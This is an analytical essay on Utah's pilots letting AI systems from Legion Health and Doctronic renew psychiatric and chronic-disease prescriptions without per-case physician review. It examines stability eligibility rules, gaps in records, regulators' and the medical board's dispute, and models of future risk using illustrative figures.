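# Can a clean recent record safely decide where an AI acts without oversight?

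## Rules that let an AI act alone when the recent record is clean

In March 2026 Utah signed an agreement that lets an AI system renew certain psychiatric prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Legion Health, a San Francisco company with its own psychiatry clinic, runs the system. Only stable patients may use it, and everyone else needs a human clinician. According to Hart's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*, eligible patients must have had no recent change of drug or dose and no psychiatric hospital stay in the last year, and they must have contact with a healthcare provider every ten refills or every six months, whichever comes first.

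A requirement of this kind is a stability rule, an eligibility rule that lets an AI handle a case unsupervised when the case's recent record is free of listed events. The period the rule covers is its look-back window, which is 12 months for Legion's hospital criterion. A stability rule is easy to apply and can be automated, and seriously ill people tend to have signs of illness in their records. But some of the worst events in medicine come on quickly in people whose past year looked fine, and it is not obvious how much a rule about the past year can guard against them.

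In a launch post on Y Combinator's *Legion Health* page, the company's founders present prescription renewals as a step towards "fully autonomous care in well-scoped pathways". If care does move in that direction, rules of this type will determine whether a human is involved for a growing share of patients.

### What the two Utah pilots cover

Hart counts 15 lower-risk maintenance medications on Legion's list, and the AI may renew one only if a clinician has already prescribed it. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 from the agreement: the antidepressants fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, citalopram, paroxetine, venlafaxine, desvenlafaxine, duloxetine, bupropion, trazodone and mirtazapine, plus buspirone and hydroxyzine, which doctors use for anxiety. The agreement excludes controlled substances (drugs that the law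 restricts because people misuse them, including many ADHD medications), benzodiazepines and sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and any drug that can't be safely renewed without fresh blood work or a heart tracing. The AI may not start a drug, switch one or change a dose.

Most people under treatment for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder take a drug on the forbidden list, which excludes them without anyone having to ask about their diagnosis. The list does not exclude a person with unrecognised bipolar disorder who takes sertraline for what looks like ordinary depression.

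The stability terms are inexact, since neither Hart nor TechRepublic gives the number of days that makes a dose change "recent". The rule on clinician contact is clearer, but its tenth-refill condition will rarely matter if each refill covers 30 days, because six months will pass long before the tenth refill. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that patients must already be on a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist.

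Utah's earlier and broader pilot is with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lists 192 drugs. The office has since removed two of them, butalbital (a barbiturate in some headache pills) and flecainide (for irregular heart rhythm), according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. That leaves the 190 that the company advertises, which range from vitamin C and hay fever tablets to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the heart failure drug furosemide, diabetes drugs, contraceptives and antidepressants.

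Doctronic's AI cannot renew controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is narrower than its wording suggests. The AI can renew metformin and levothyroxine, even though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists kidney and thyroid tests among the information that can bear on a renewal.

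Doctronic's agreement sets no fixed look-back window. Its AI queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, and must pass the case to a clinician if a newer prescription shows a different dose or schedule. The AI also asks the patient about recent changes in chronic conditions and new medical events. Each drug has a limit on refills before the patient must see a clinician. The pilot therefore has only a loose stability rule, and most of the judgement about stability depends on the AI's conversation with the patient.

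Eleven of the 13 Legion drugs that TechRepublic names are also on Doctronic's list, so the same prescription can fall under different rules. Legion bars anyone with a hospital stay in the past year, so it must turn away someone who left a psychiatric hospital two months ago on an unchanged dose of sertraline. Doctronic has no such bar, and the outcome there depends on whether the AI's questions reveal the hospital stay and how the AI interprets it. The questions may well reveal it, but relying on them is a different kind of protection from barring everyone with a recent stay.

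Both pilots were part of a growing state programme in the autumn of 2026. In October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, covered them alongside two newer pilots from Nolla and August AI, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health were also joining. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the programme's uses now include acne care and postpartum physical therapy. Doctronic's first 12-month term ran to October 2026, and the state must make a new decision for the pilot to continue. Legion's term, counted from its signing in mid-March, runs to March 2027. In each pilot, clinicians had to approve the AI's first renewals. The state's own medical licensing board has called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended, as Hooper Lundy describes in *Utah Medical Board Challenges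 State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

### One request, from start to finish

Imagine a 40-year-old man who has taken the same dose of sertraline for two years. He has never been in a psychiatric hospital, and he saw his psychiatrist four months ago. He asks Legion's chatbot for a refill.

The stability rule first admits the patient because his drug is on the list, nothing in the look-back window disqualifies him, and his last contact with a clinician was within six months. He opts in to the service, proves his identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI then runs the check at the time of request, the questions and record look-ups it completes on an admitted case before it acts. Hart says the chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects and whether the drug is working, and then about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. TechRepublic adds worsening symptoms and signs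 of mania, an abnormally elevated and often reckless state in which people may hardly sleep.

If all the patient's answers fall within the limits, the AI sends the renewal to his pharmacy. The renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but after the pilot's first stage that physician is not required to read the request first. If any answer falls outside the limits, the system must hand him to a clinician, which is called escalation. He can also ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist can send the case back. Urgent cases are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. That could mean three eight-hour working days, and the provider's decision may come later.

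Physicians closely review the first 1,250 renewal requests, then retrospectively audit a sample of about 5 to 10 percent of later ones. No clinician would read the other 90 percent or more unless a complaint or an incident drew attention to one.

A second version of this case is the same except that the man begins a manic episode ten days before the request. He stops needing sleep, starts three business ventures and feels better than he has in years. This is a sudden transition, a fast move from a stable to a dangerous state, like a relapse of psychosis or a cardiac arrest. His record is still clean because no one has had occasion to add to it, so the stability rule still admits him. Only the check at the time of the request could stop the renewal. Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that no single answer from a patient is enough to release a drug, and the founders' launch post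 describes a safety review that also draws on the patient's chart. Here the chart would add little, because its latest entry is four months old.

How well the check does its job comes down to two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it lets through. Both operate on whatever residual risk the stability rule has left, that is, on the risk that remains among the cases the rule admits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule admits 10,000 requests of which 1 percent are dangerous, and that the check has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent:

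| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| AI renews | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The residual risk here is 1 percent. The check lowers the share of dangerous cases among actual renewals to about 0.2 percent (20 out of 9,425), but it also escalates 495 people who were fine. Whether 20 is tolerable depends on what happens to those patients and how many of them a busy human prescriber would also have missed.

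The table describes only the day of the request, but Doctronic may renew a drug for up to 90 days. Even a perfect check on day one could not catch a condition that worsens in the fourth week. The risk during the renewal period depends on the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs among those who have not yet had it. A stability rule helps with this only if people with clean records have a lower hazard than others during that period.

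### Three kinds of failure

An AI that handles renewals can go wrong in three ways, and a change that reduces one can easily increase another.

An AI that renews prescriptions can renew a drug that was right when the doctor prescribed it but has since become harmful. Smith, the chair of Utah's medical board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed. The state's memorandum also lists a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI, the class that includes sertraline), because antidepressants can set off mania in some people with that condition. Another of its examples is pregnancy, since a range of drugs can harm a fetus.

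The AI can also renew the right drug and miss that the patient is getting worse. A woman with heart failure might still need her furosemide but have gained three kilos of fluid in a week and need to be seen in a clinic. The tablets do her no harm, but she has lost a chance for someone to examine her. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that he attends to what patients leave out and how they present themselves as well as what they say, and a text exchange offers less of that information.

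How much this second loss should count against the AI depends on what the patient would have had otherwise. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum, covering clinicians in primary care frequently approve refills from a queue with limited review of the individual patient, although national data on how closely they look are sparse. Kious himself thinks most psychiatrists are happy to refill for established patients without an appointment, except for patients they are worried about. That exception is important because a psychiatrist who has known someone for years may have reasons for worry that never appear on a form.

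The opposite error is to refuse a refill, or to escalate a request that then waits until the tablets run out. Someone who abruptly stops an antidepressant risks withdrawal symptoms and relapse, and someone who stops a blood thinner risks a stroke. The memorandum cites an estimate of around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with people not taking their medication, and costs of $100–300 billion. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle used the same death toll in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. These totals show that refusal is not automatically safe, but they cover every reason people miss doses, such as cost, forgetfulness and dislike of side effects, so they don't measure how many lives faster refills would save.

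So far the visible errors at Doctronic seem to lean towards caution. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told the Inquirer that the system often passed uncontroversial decisions up to doctors. A patient who is wrongly refused a renewal will often be able to get the drug in the meantime, because a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The drug must be non-controlled and in current use by the patient, and the refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. No comparable arrangement exists for a patient whose renewal went through smoothly while something else was going wrong.

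There is reason to expect harmful renewals and missed deterioration to cluster in sudden transitions, because slow decline usually leaves signs in the record. A depression that deepens over four months tends to bring a dose increase or an extra appointment, either of which can disqualify the patient from AI renewal. Several refill requests may also fall within those months, each with its own questions. A fast change may leave no sign before the crisis itself. The stability rule therefore removes many of the patients whose danger shows up in records, so a larger share of the danger among those it admits will be the kind that doesn't show up there.

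A sudden transition can also cause both failures at once. In the man with the manic episode, the sertraline may be worsening the mania, and no one knows that he needs urgent care. The same goes for a patient on apixaban with a bleeding ulcer. The transition can also make the check meant to catch it less reliable. That check is the only source of fresh information, and a person in early mania often feels wonderful and will say so when asked.

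This argument is about where the remaining harm will occur, and it leaves open how much there will be. The total could stay small if people with clean records take sudden turns rarely enough. But even if the average risk among admitted patients is low, the rule may give almost no protection against the events people fear most.

### Older rules of the same kind

The idea of letting a less supervised process handle patients who look stable predates Utah's use of it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and gives a screening result without a doctor's interpretation. The FDA limited it to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision, floaters, or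 a history of laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.

The FDA also excluded pregnant women, because retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy and the software was not meant for rapidly progressive disease. The agency based this exclusion on how fast the condition could change, not on the patient's record. That concern applies directly to Utah. Legion's AI must also escalate pregnant patients, but neither pilot has a general exclusion for people whose condition is liable to change quickly.

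England's National Health Service has offered repeat dispensing for about two decades. A GP issues a batch of prescriptions covering up to a year, and the pharmacy dispenses them in instalments without going back to the practice each time. The scheme is for patients with long-term conditions whose treatment is stable and unlikely to change during that time. Before each instalment, the pharmacist must be satisfied that the patient is still taking the drug properly, has no side effects that call for a review, and has had no relevant change in health or other medicines.

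The sequence is close to Utah's, with a judgement of stability followed by a short check every time. But a GP with access to the patient's full record judges stability, and a pharmacist does the check, often in person with a patient they have met before. Utah's AI office concedes a similar point in its memorandum, where it compares Doctronic with American pharmacists who issue emergency refills. A face-to-face conversation, and perhaps the pharmacist's memory of the patient, supply information that an exchange of text messages does not. The long use of repeat dispensing is therefore some evidence that stability rules can work when a person does the check, but weaker evidence that they can work when a chatbot does it.

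The people in these older schemes also help detect when something has gone wrong. A pharmacist who hands over tablets every month may notice that a regular customer looks ill or has stopped coming. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the company must report any adverse outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient ends up in an emergency department and no one there connects the event with a refill five weeks earlier, the company may never find out. The detection delay is the time between a sudden transition and when someone able to act learns of it. For a patient who feels fine or lives alone, it could last until the next request. Assessing any stability rule therefore means asking how much risk remains among those it admits and who would notice if something went wrong.

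## What the rule can and cannot see

A stability rule can exclude a patient only for events that appear in the information available to the AI. The two Utah pilots use up to three sources: pharmacy fill records, clinicians' health records, and the patient's own answers. A change of dose may appear in all three within a week, but the first days of a manic episode may not appear in any of them.

### Pharmacy fill records and health records

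A fill record lists the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to a person, with doses and dates. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), Doctronic's AI first matches a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label to the patient's verified identity, then checks the fill record in Surescripts for anything newer. This check works well for changes that lead to a purchase. If a cardiologist doubles a dose on Monday and the patient collects the new tablets on Wednesday, the change should soon appear in the record, and the AI must escalate.

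Other changes are harder to find this way. When a doctor tells a patient to stop a drug, no dispensing entry is created. The only trace is a missing refill, which may take three months to appear if the patient has a 90-day supply. If the patient asks the AI to renew the drug anyway, out of habit or because they liked it, the bottle and the fill history will both look in order. A hospital stay shows up only if the patient leaves with a new prescription and fills it. Diagnoses, blood results and a doctor's worries don't show up at all.

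Health records contain much of the missing information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the difference in its memorandum of 6 May 2026, which considered whether Doctronic should need access to them. The records can include laboratory trends, blood pressure readings, diagnoses that a patient might not volunteer, a bad reaction after a single dose, hospital discharge summaries, and a clinician's suspicion that a patient isn't taking their tablets.

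But a health record is only as recent as the patient's last contact with someone who updates it, and most people have records in several places. By 2021, according to the memorandum, about 96 percent of the country's nonfederal acute care hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians used certified electronic systems, but these systems often don't exchange information smoothly. Pharmacists frequently find discrepancies in medication lists when patients move between hospitals, clinics and pharmacies.

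| Event | Fill record | Health record | Patient's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dose, collected | Within days | After the visit | If asked |
| Doctor stops the drug | Only as a missing refill | After the visit | If the patient accepts the advice |
| New diagnosis, no new drug | Never | After the visit | If the patient knows and believes it |
| Falling kidney function | Never | After a blood test | Rarely before symptoms |
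| Early mania | Never | Once someone seeks care | Often unrecognised |
| Suicidal thoughts | Never | If disclosed at a visit | If disclosed |

Access to health records would therefore help most with dangers a clinician already knows about. It would do little for the man in the previous section whose manic episode began ten days before his request, because no clinician had seen him since. A note about an earlier episode might justify more caution with him, but it couldn't show that a new one had started.

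### A diagnosis that never reaches the pharmacy

The memorandum gives the example of a new bipolar diagnosis in a patient on an SSRI. Such a patient might be a woman of 34 whose family doctor has prescribed her sertraline for depression for three years. In May she spends two weeks sleeping three hours a night and running up debts, and her sister takes her to a clinic in another town. A psychiatrist there diagnoses bipolar disorder, enters it in the clinic's record, and advises her to stop sertraline and start a mood stabiliser. By then she feels better. She doubts the diagnosis, never fills the new prescription, and in June asks Doctronic to renew the sertraline.

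Her fill history shows the same drug at the same dose, collected on time for three years. When the AI asks about changes in chronic conditions and new medical events, she says there have been none, and she believes it. Doctronic's agreement also requires the AI to escalate when it detects conflicting information, but her answer matches her fill history. One line in the clinic's record would have changed the outcome. A pharmacy entry for lithium or another mood stabiliser probably would have too, so ignoring her psychiatrist's advice has made her look more stable.

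Legion would probably turn this woman away, since its patients need a treatment plan from a licensed psychiatrist, according to PYMNTS. But a Legion patient who received the same diagnosis at an outside clinic would pose much the same problem, unless the clinic's note reached Legion's chart or the patient mentioned the diagnosis.

### Missing data widens eligibility

In each of these cases, the patient qualifies because the AI has no record of any event the rule lists. Either no such event occurred or no record of it reached the AI, and the rule treats both situations as stability.

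The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of applicants who have had a disqualifying event during the look-back window, and c the share of those events that the available records capture. If the rule excludes everyone with a captured event and nobody else, the share of admitted patients who should have been excluded is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc). Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 percent of 10,000 applicants have had such an event:

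| Events captured | Patients excluded | Patients admitted | Admitted despite an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 400 | 9,600 | 100 (1.0 percent) |
| 50 percent | 250 | 9,750 | 250 (2.6 percent) |
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 500 (5.0 percent) |

With worse records, the rule admits more patients, and all of the extra patients are ones it was meant to exclude. A company that judged its system by how many patients it served without a human would therefore rate the version with worse records slightly higher.

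The gaps are also unlikely to be spread evenly across patients. Someone who sees the same doctor four times a year has many chances to have a problem recorded, while someone who moves between urgent care clinics has few, and those entries are scattered. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and counts such patients among those the pilot might help most. That may well be true, but their clean records are less informative because fewer clinicians have had the chance to write anything in them.

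One remedy is to escalate whenever a record is unavailable. That would close the gap for recorded events, but it would also send many healthy people to a clinician or leave them without a refill. Much of the argument in Utah has been about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

### The licensing board's objection and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, checking the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that, the board wrote, patients may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment "for months or years".

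The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the professional licensing division and the AI office noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. They answered that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. They therefore considered the pilot already safe and at the standard of care. They added that the AI must screen for side effects and interactions in every phase, and that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, several of which the state adopted. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* noted that the reply did not give those reviewers' overall conclusions.

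The state's main answer in April was that a physician approved each renewal. That was a good answer then, but it was temporary by design, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the AI can work without a physician. Physician approval also helps with missing data only if the physician has information that the AI lacks. A physician who reads the AI's interview with the woman on sertraline and the same fill history is no more likely than the AI to learn about her diagnosis.

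According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board voted unanimously on 21 May to ratify the letter, although two public members explained why they had not signed it. By then the AI office had issued its memorandum, which addressed the question of records much more directly than the April reply had.

### Why the state chose encouragement over a requirement

Doctronic's pilot is for chronic illness. The memorandum concedes to critics that this is where a patient's history over time is most informative to a clinician, because the question is whether a drug still suits someone whose kidney function, blood pressure, mood or other conditions may have changed since the last visit. The office also acknowledges that neither one look at Surescripts nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures such changes.

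The office then considered three options. Option A would let the AI renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a new record. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of those steps on the patient's first or second visit, but patients could decline both and still get their renewal. The company would note patients' reasons for declining, such as privacy or having no previous doctor. Option C would change nothing.

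It recommended Option B for three reasons. It judged Option A's extra safety to be modest, because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which recent clinical data matter most. It thought the information available under Option B was comparable to what several ordinary renewal channels use. It also expected the pilot to produce valuable evidence on AI renewals and on why patients and providers struggle to share records, and thought a strict requirement would reduce that evidence.

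The first reason has some support. Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the 190 drugs low risk, although she also warns of scope creep. If a patient's record contains nothing that could make a hay fever tablet dangerous, it hardly matters that the AI can't read it. But the memorandum's examples of useful record entries include kidney results for metformin and a bipolar diagnosis for SSRIs, and Doctronic is allowed to renew both. The memorandum's closing pages also propose requiring laboratory results for some drugs that are still on the list. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the list has already dealt with the problem.

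The third reason depends on what the pilot measures. The reasons for declines would show why records are missing, but to learn how often a missing record leads to a bad renewal, someone would have to obtain the records afterwards and compare them with the information the AI had. Daniel Aaron, a law professor and physician at the University of Utah, told KUER that he sees flaws in how Doctronic collects data and fears the pilot could harm patients and produce poor evidence.

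Option B also has a selection problem. Most people who refuse to share a record will do so for innocent reasons or to save time, but some may refuse because they know what is in it. A patient who disputes a psychiatric diagnosis, for example, has an obvious motive to withhold it. The rule would still admit these patients, so it offers the least protection when the record would matter most. Slides from the State of Utah list improved requirements on health records and continuity of care among changes to the pilot, so the state has at least moved away from Option C.

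### Rules without data

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the licensing board on 25 June and urged it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. The college argued that a clinician handling a refill request may discover a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. It therefore wanted evaluations to test whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, as well as whether it reaches the same decision as a physician.

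In August, Jaiswal and colleagues published *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* in JAMA Internal Medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), they noted that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system can read a patient's laboratory results or physician notes, and concluded, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." An escalation protocol may list every warning sign in the textbook, but listing a sign is useless if the AI has no way to learn that it is present.

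The argument is strongest for facts that the patient doesn't know either. A man whose potassium has risen on spironolactone, a heart failure drug that Doctronic can renew, may feel nothing, so the AI can't find out by asking him. It is supposed to ask whether he has had the appropriate blood tests, but he can truthfully say yes without knowing the result. The argument is weaker for pregnancy, a recent hospital stay or a new drug from another doctor, because the patient usually knows and the AI can ask. But without the record, the AI has to rely on the patient's answer, which it cannot check.

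### How closely do humans look?

The best defence of the pilot is that critics compare it with an ideal. The board describes what a renewal should involve, but many real renewals involve much less. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic said clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz argued in Medical Economics (2026) that the AI makes checks that a doctor's visit leaves out. The memorandum adds that telehealth companies have renewed drugs for years, typically without patients' earlier records, and that most states let pharmacists continue a treatment on dispensing history alone when they can't reach the prescriber. It says that requiring full records from Doctronic would hold the AI to a standard that several conventional channels don't meet.

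Renewing a prescription without a full record is not always reckless. An AI that asks every patient about side effects, allergies and new diagnoses may well catch more problems than a covering doctor who clears 60 requests in a lunch break without asking any questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions anecdotal feedback that the system sometimes takes a more thorough history.

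It is less clear how far the comparison holds, partly because nobody has good figures for the human side. The memorandum's source on hurried approval from a queue is a pharmacy journal article about the risks of disconnected records. The memorandum also says that this way of working is known to contribute to medication errors, so matching it would be a low standard.

The human channels also contain information that doesn't show in the renewal. A covering doctor who spends ten seconds on a request usually works in the practice's own record system, where an abnormal result or a colleague's warning may be on the screen. Even if the doctor overlooks it, the colleague who ordered the test may not. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers the patient until the prescriber is available, whereas the AI takes over the prescriber's decision. The telehealth companies are the closest match, since their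 clinicians also lack earlier records, but we can't judge how safe that practice is from regulators' tolerance of it.

The right comparison depends on the patient. For someone with no regular doctor whose tablets have run out, the realistic alternatives to the AI are a stranger on a video call or no drug, and the AI compares well with both. For someone whose own practice would have handled the request, using the AI may move the decision away from where their record is held. A single average over both groups would hide this difference. Option B also treats the groups the same, although it could feasibly require the record where one is readily available and be more lenient where none exists.

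### What patients' answers reveal

Of the inputs, only the patient's answers can be up to date on the day of the request. Doctronic's AI takes a structured history, while Legion's patients answer "a few targeted questions about how they are doing" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*).

Alan Smith, the licensing board's chair, told the May meeting that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out intentionally and unintentionally. A patient who forgets a drug may remember when asked in a different way, and an AI with unlimited patience could be good at rephrasing questions. A patient in early mania doesn't think anything is wrong, so asking about hours of sleep and recent spending helps more than asking about mood. Most questions, however well phrased, will fail with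 a patient who has decided to conceal something.

Suicidal thoughts belong partly to that last group. Legion's AI must escalate immediately if it detects them, but unless something in the chart or the conversation suggests them, it can detect them only if the patient discloses them. Some people who die by suicide denied having such thoughts when last asked. Some hide the thoughts out of shame or fear of being hospitalized. Others answer truthfully and become suicidal later, since these thoughts can come and go within days or even hours.

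The setting gives patients another reason not to disclose suicidal thoughts. A person who opens the chat wants a refill, and can probably guess that answering yes to the question about suicide will delay it. But some people may find it easier to tell a machine than a doctor they will have to face again. How much protection the question gives depends heavily on which effect is larger among Legion's patients, and finding that out would take data.

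The check's sensitivity depends on whether patients have suicidal thoughts when they make the request, whether they disclose them, and whether the AI recognises the disclosure. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 100 admitted patients who will attempt suicide before their renewed supply runs out, 60 have suicidal thoughts on the day they make the request. If 60 percent of those 60 would admit it when asked, 36 patients give an answer that should trigger escalation. An AI that recognises 95 percent of such answers escalates about 34 of the 100 patients, and a flawless AI would escalate only 36. To do much better, the system would have to get more people to disclose, ask again during the renewal period, or consult someone who knows the patient.

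Even 34 would be better than what a doctor achieves by renewing prescriptions from a queue and asking nothing. It compares less favourably with a psychiatrist who sees the patient, because the psychiatrist can notice a flat voice or an unwashed shirt and doubt the patient's answer.

Physician review of the AI's decisions is unlikely to expose this weakness. If a patient types that they have no thoughts of suicide, the reviewing physician reads the same denial and will usually agree that the renewal was appropriate. The state has invited the licensing board to examine how often the AI and physicians agree and how often the AI escalates. Neither figure measures how many of the denials were false. To learn that, someone would have to find out what happened to the patients after their renewals.

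## What a clean record says about future risk

Even if every record is complete and every patient answers truthfully, a stability rule protects people only if those with a clean past year are less likely than others to come to harm in the months ahead. The size of this difference depends on why the events happen, and it can vary greatly between two groups of patients with the same average risk.

Suppose a medical condition has a hazard of 0.30 relapses a year. A patient's chance of relapse on any one day is about 1 in 1,200. The chance of at least one relapse over a whole year is 1 − e^(−0.30), or 26 percent. This is below 30 percent because some relapses happen to people who have already had one that year.

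### If everyone has the same hazard

Suppose first that all patients have this hazard and that it never changes. The chance of a clean year is then 74 percent, and the chance of two in a row is 55 percent. Dividing 55 by 74 gives the chance that someone with one clean year will have another, which is again 74 percent, so a first clean year doesn't make a second more likely.

A stability rule for these patients would exclude the 26 percent who relapsed last year and admit the other 74 percent, who would have 74 percent of next year's relapses. Even with perfect records and the rule applied exactly as written, it would be no better than excluding the same number of patients at random.

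### If people differ

Now suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 patients have a hazard of 0.05 a year and the other 2,000 have a hazard of 1.30. The average is still 0.30. About 95 percent of the low-risk patients will have a clean year, compared with 27 percent of the high-risk ones, so roughly 7,610 low-risk and 545 high-risk patients will have clean records. Their average hazard is about 0.13, less than half that of the whole group. No patient's risk has fallen; the average is lower because fewer of the patients with clean records are high-risk.

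Real patients have many levels of risk, not just two, and statisticians often describe the spread of hazards with a gamma distribution. Its average is a/b, where a is the shape and b is the rate. The smaller a is, the more unequal people's hazards are. With a = 1, the standard deviation of the hazard equals the average, and with a = 0.25 it is twice the average, which means many people have almost no risk and a few have a great deal.

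The gamma distribution is popular partly because it makes the effect of a clean record easy to calculate. Before the record is considered, the probability density of a hazard λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). If events happen to each person at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process), someone with hazard λ stays clean for T years with probability e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution with b + T in place of b. The expected rate after T clean years is therefore a/(b + T).

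For an average of 0.30, b must equal a/0.30. With a = 1, b is 3.33, and one clean year lowers the expected rate to 1/4.33, or about 0.23. With a = 0.25, b is 0.83, and one clean year lowers it to 0.25/1.83, or about 0.14.

| Clean years | No variation | a = 1 | a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

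The value of a clean year depends on how much patients differ, and measuring that takes data on many patients. If every patient had the same hazard, the variance in the number of relapses per patient in a year would equal the average, 0.30. With a = 1 it would be 0.39, and with a = 0.25 it would be 0.66. Before choosing a window, a company with a few thousand old records could make a rough estimate of a.

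A clean record is less informative when the event is rare. If m is the average rate, a clean record of T years lowers the expected rate to m/(1 + mT/a). For an event that strikes 3 patients in 1,000 each year, even with a = 0.25, a clean year lowers the expected rate by only about 1 percent. Almost everyone has a clean record for an event that rare, so the record does little to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The same arithmetic limits what a run of renewals without a serious error can show about an AI. A stability rule can predict rare disasters only through more common events that tend to happen to the same people, such as dose changes and hospital stays, and how well it predicts them depends on how strongly the two are correlated.

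### If people switch between states

Both models assume that each person's hazard stays the same, which poorly describes someone who is well for years and then becomes manic within a week. A two-state model fits better. Patients in the stable state leave it at some rate q. Patients in the unstable state have the relapses and emergencies that appear in records, and most of them eventually recover.

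In this model, a clean record is evidence that the patient is stable now, because an unstable patient would probably have shown some sign of it. The record contains no information about when a stable patient will become unstable.

Let p be the chance that a patient with a clean record is already unstable. The chance that this patient is unstable at some point in the next year is p + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−q)). If q is 0.10 a year:

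| Chance of being unstable already (p) | Chance of being unstable at some point in the next year |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14.0 percent |
| 2 percent | 11.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 10.4 percent |
| 0 | 9.5 percent |

A longer or more thorough look at the record can lower p, but not quite to zero, because someone who became unstable yesterday still has a clean record however far back the rule looks. Even extending the window from one year to ten cannot bring the total risk below 9.5 percent, the yearly chance of leaving the stable state when q is 0.10.

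The two models also differ in how informative older clean months are. If people have fixed hazards, a clean month three years ago is as informative as a recent one. If they switch between states, the last few weeks matter most, and a fresh check is more informative than a longer window, especially when the renewal period is short. Over 90 days, the chance of leaving the stable state is only about 2.4 percent, so if p is 2 percent, people who were already unstable on the day of the request account for almost half of the total risk.

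Real patients probably switch between states, some more often than others. If so, a longer window lowers the average q of the admitted group because a larger share of them rarely leave the stable state, but it doesn't change any individual's q. Only relapse studies can show how large q is for psychiatric patients.

### Low risk and most of the failures

The patients a stability rule admits can have a low risk of failure, meaning serious harm in the next year, and still account for most failures. Supporters of the rule cite the risk for a person it admits, while critics cite the share of all failures that occur among the people it admits.

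Suppose that a rule admits 8,000 of 10,000 patients, and that the admitted patients have half the risk of the excluded ones:

| | Patients | Risk in the next year | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 2,000 | 4 percent | 80 | 33 percent |
| Admitted | 8,000 | 2 percent | 160 | 67 percent |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.4 percent | 240 | 100 percent |

The group the rule admits has half the risk of the excluded patients, but two thirds of the failures occur in it because it is so large. If s is the share of patients admitted and k is their risk divided by that of the excluded patients, the admitted group's share of failures is sk/(sk + 1 − s). When 80 percent of patients qualify, they account for fewer than half of the failures only if their risk is less than a quarter of the excluded patients' risk.

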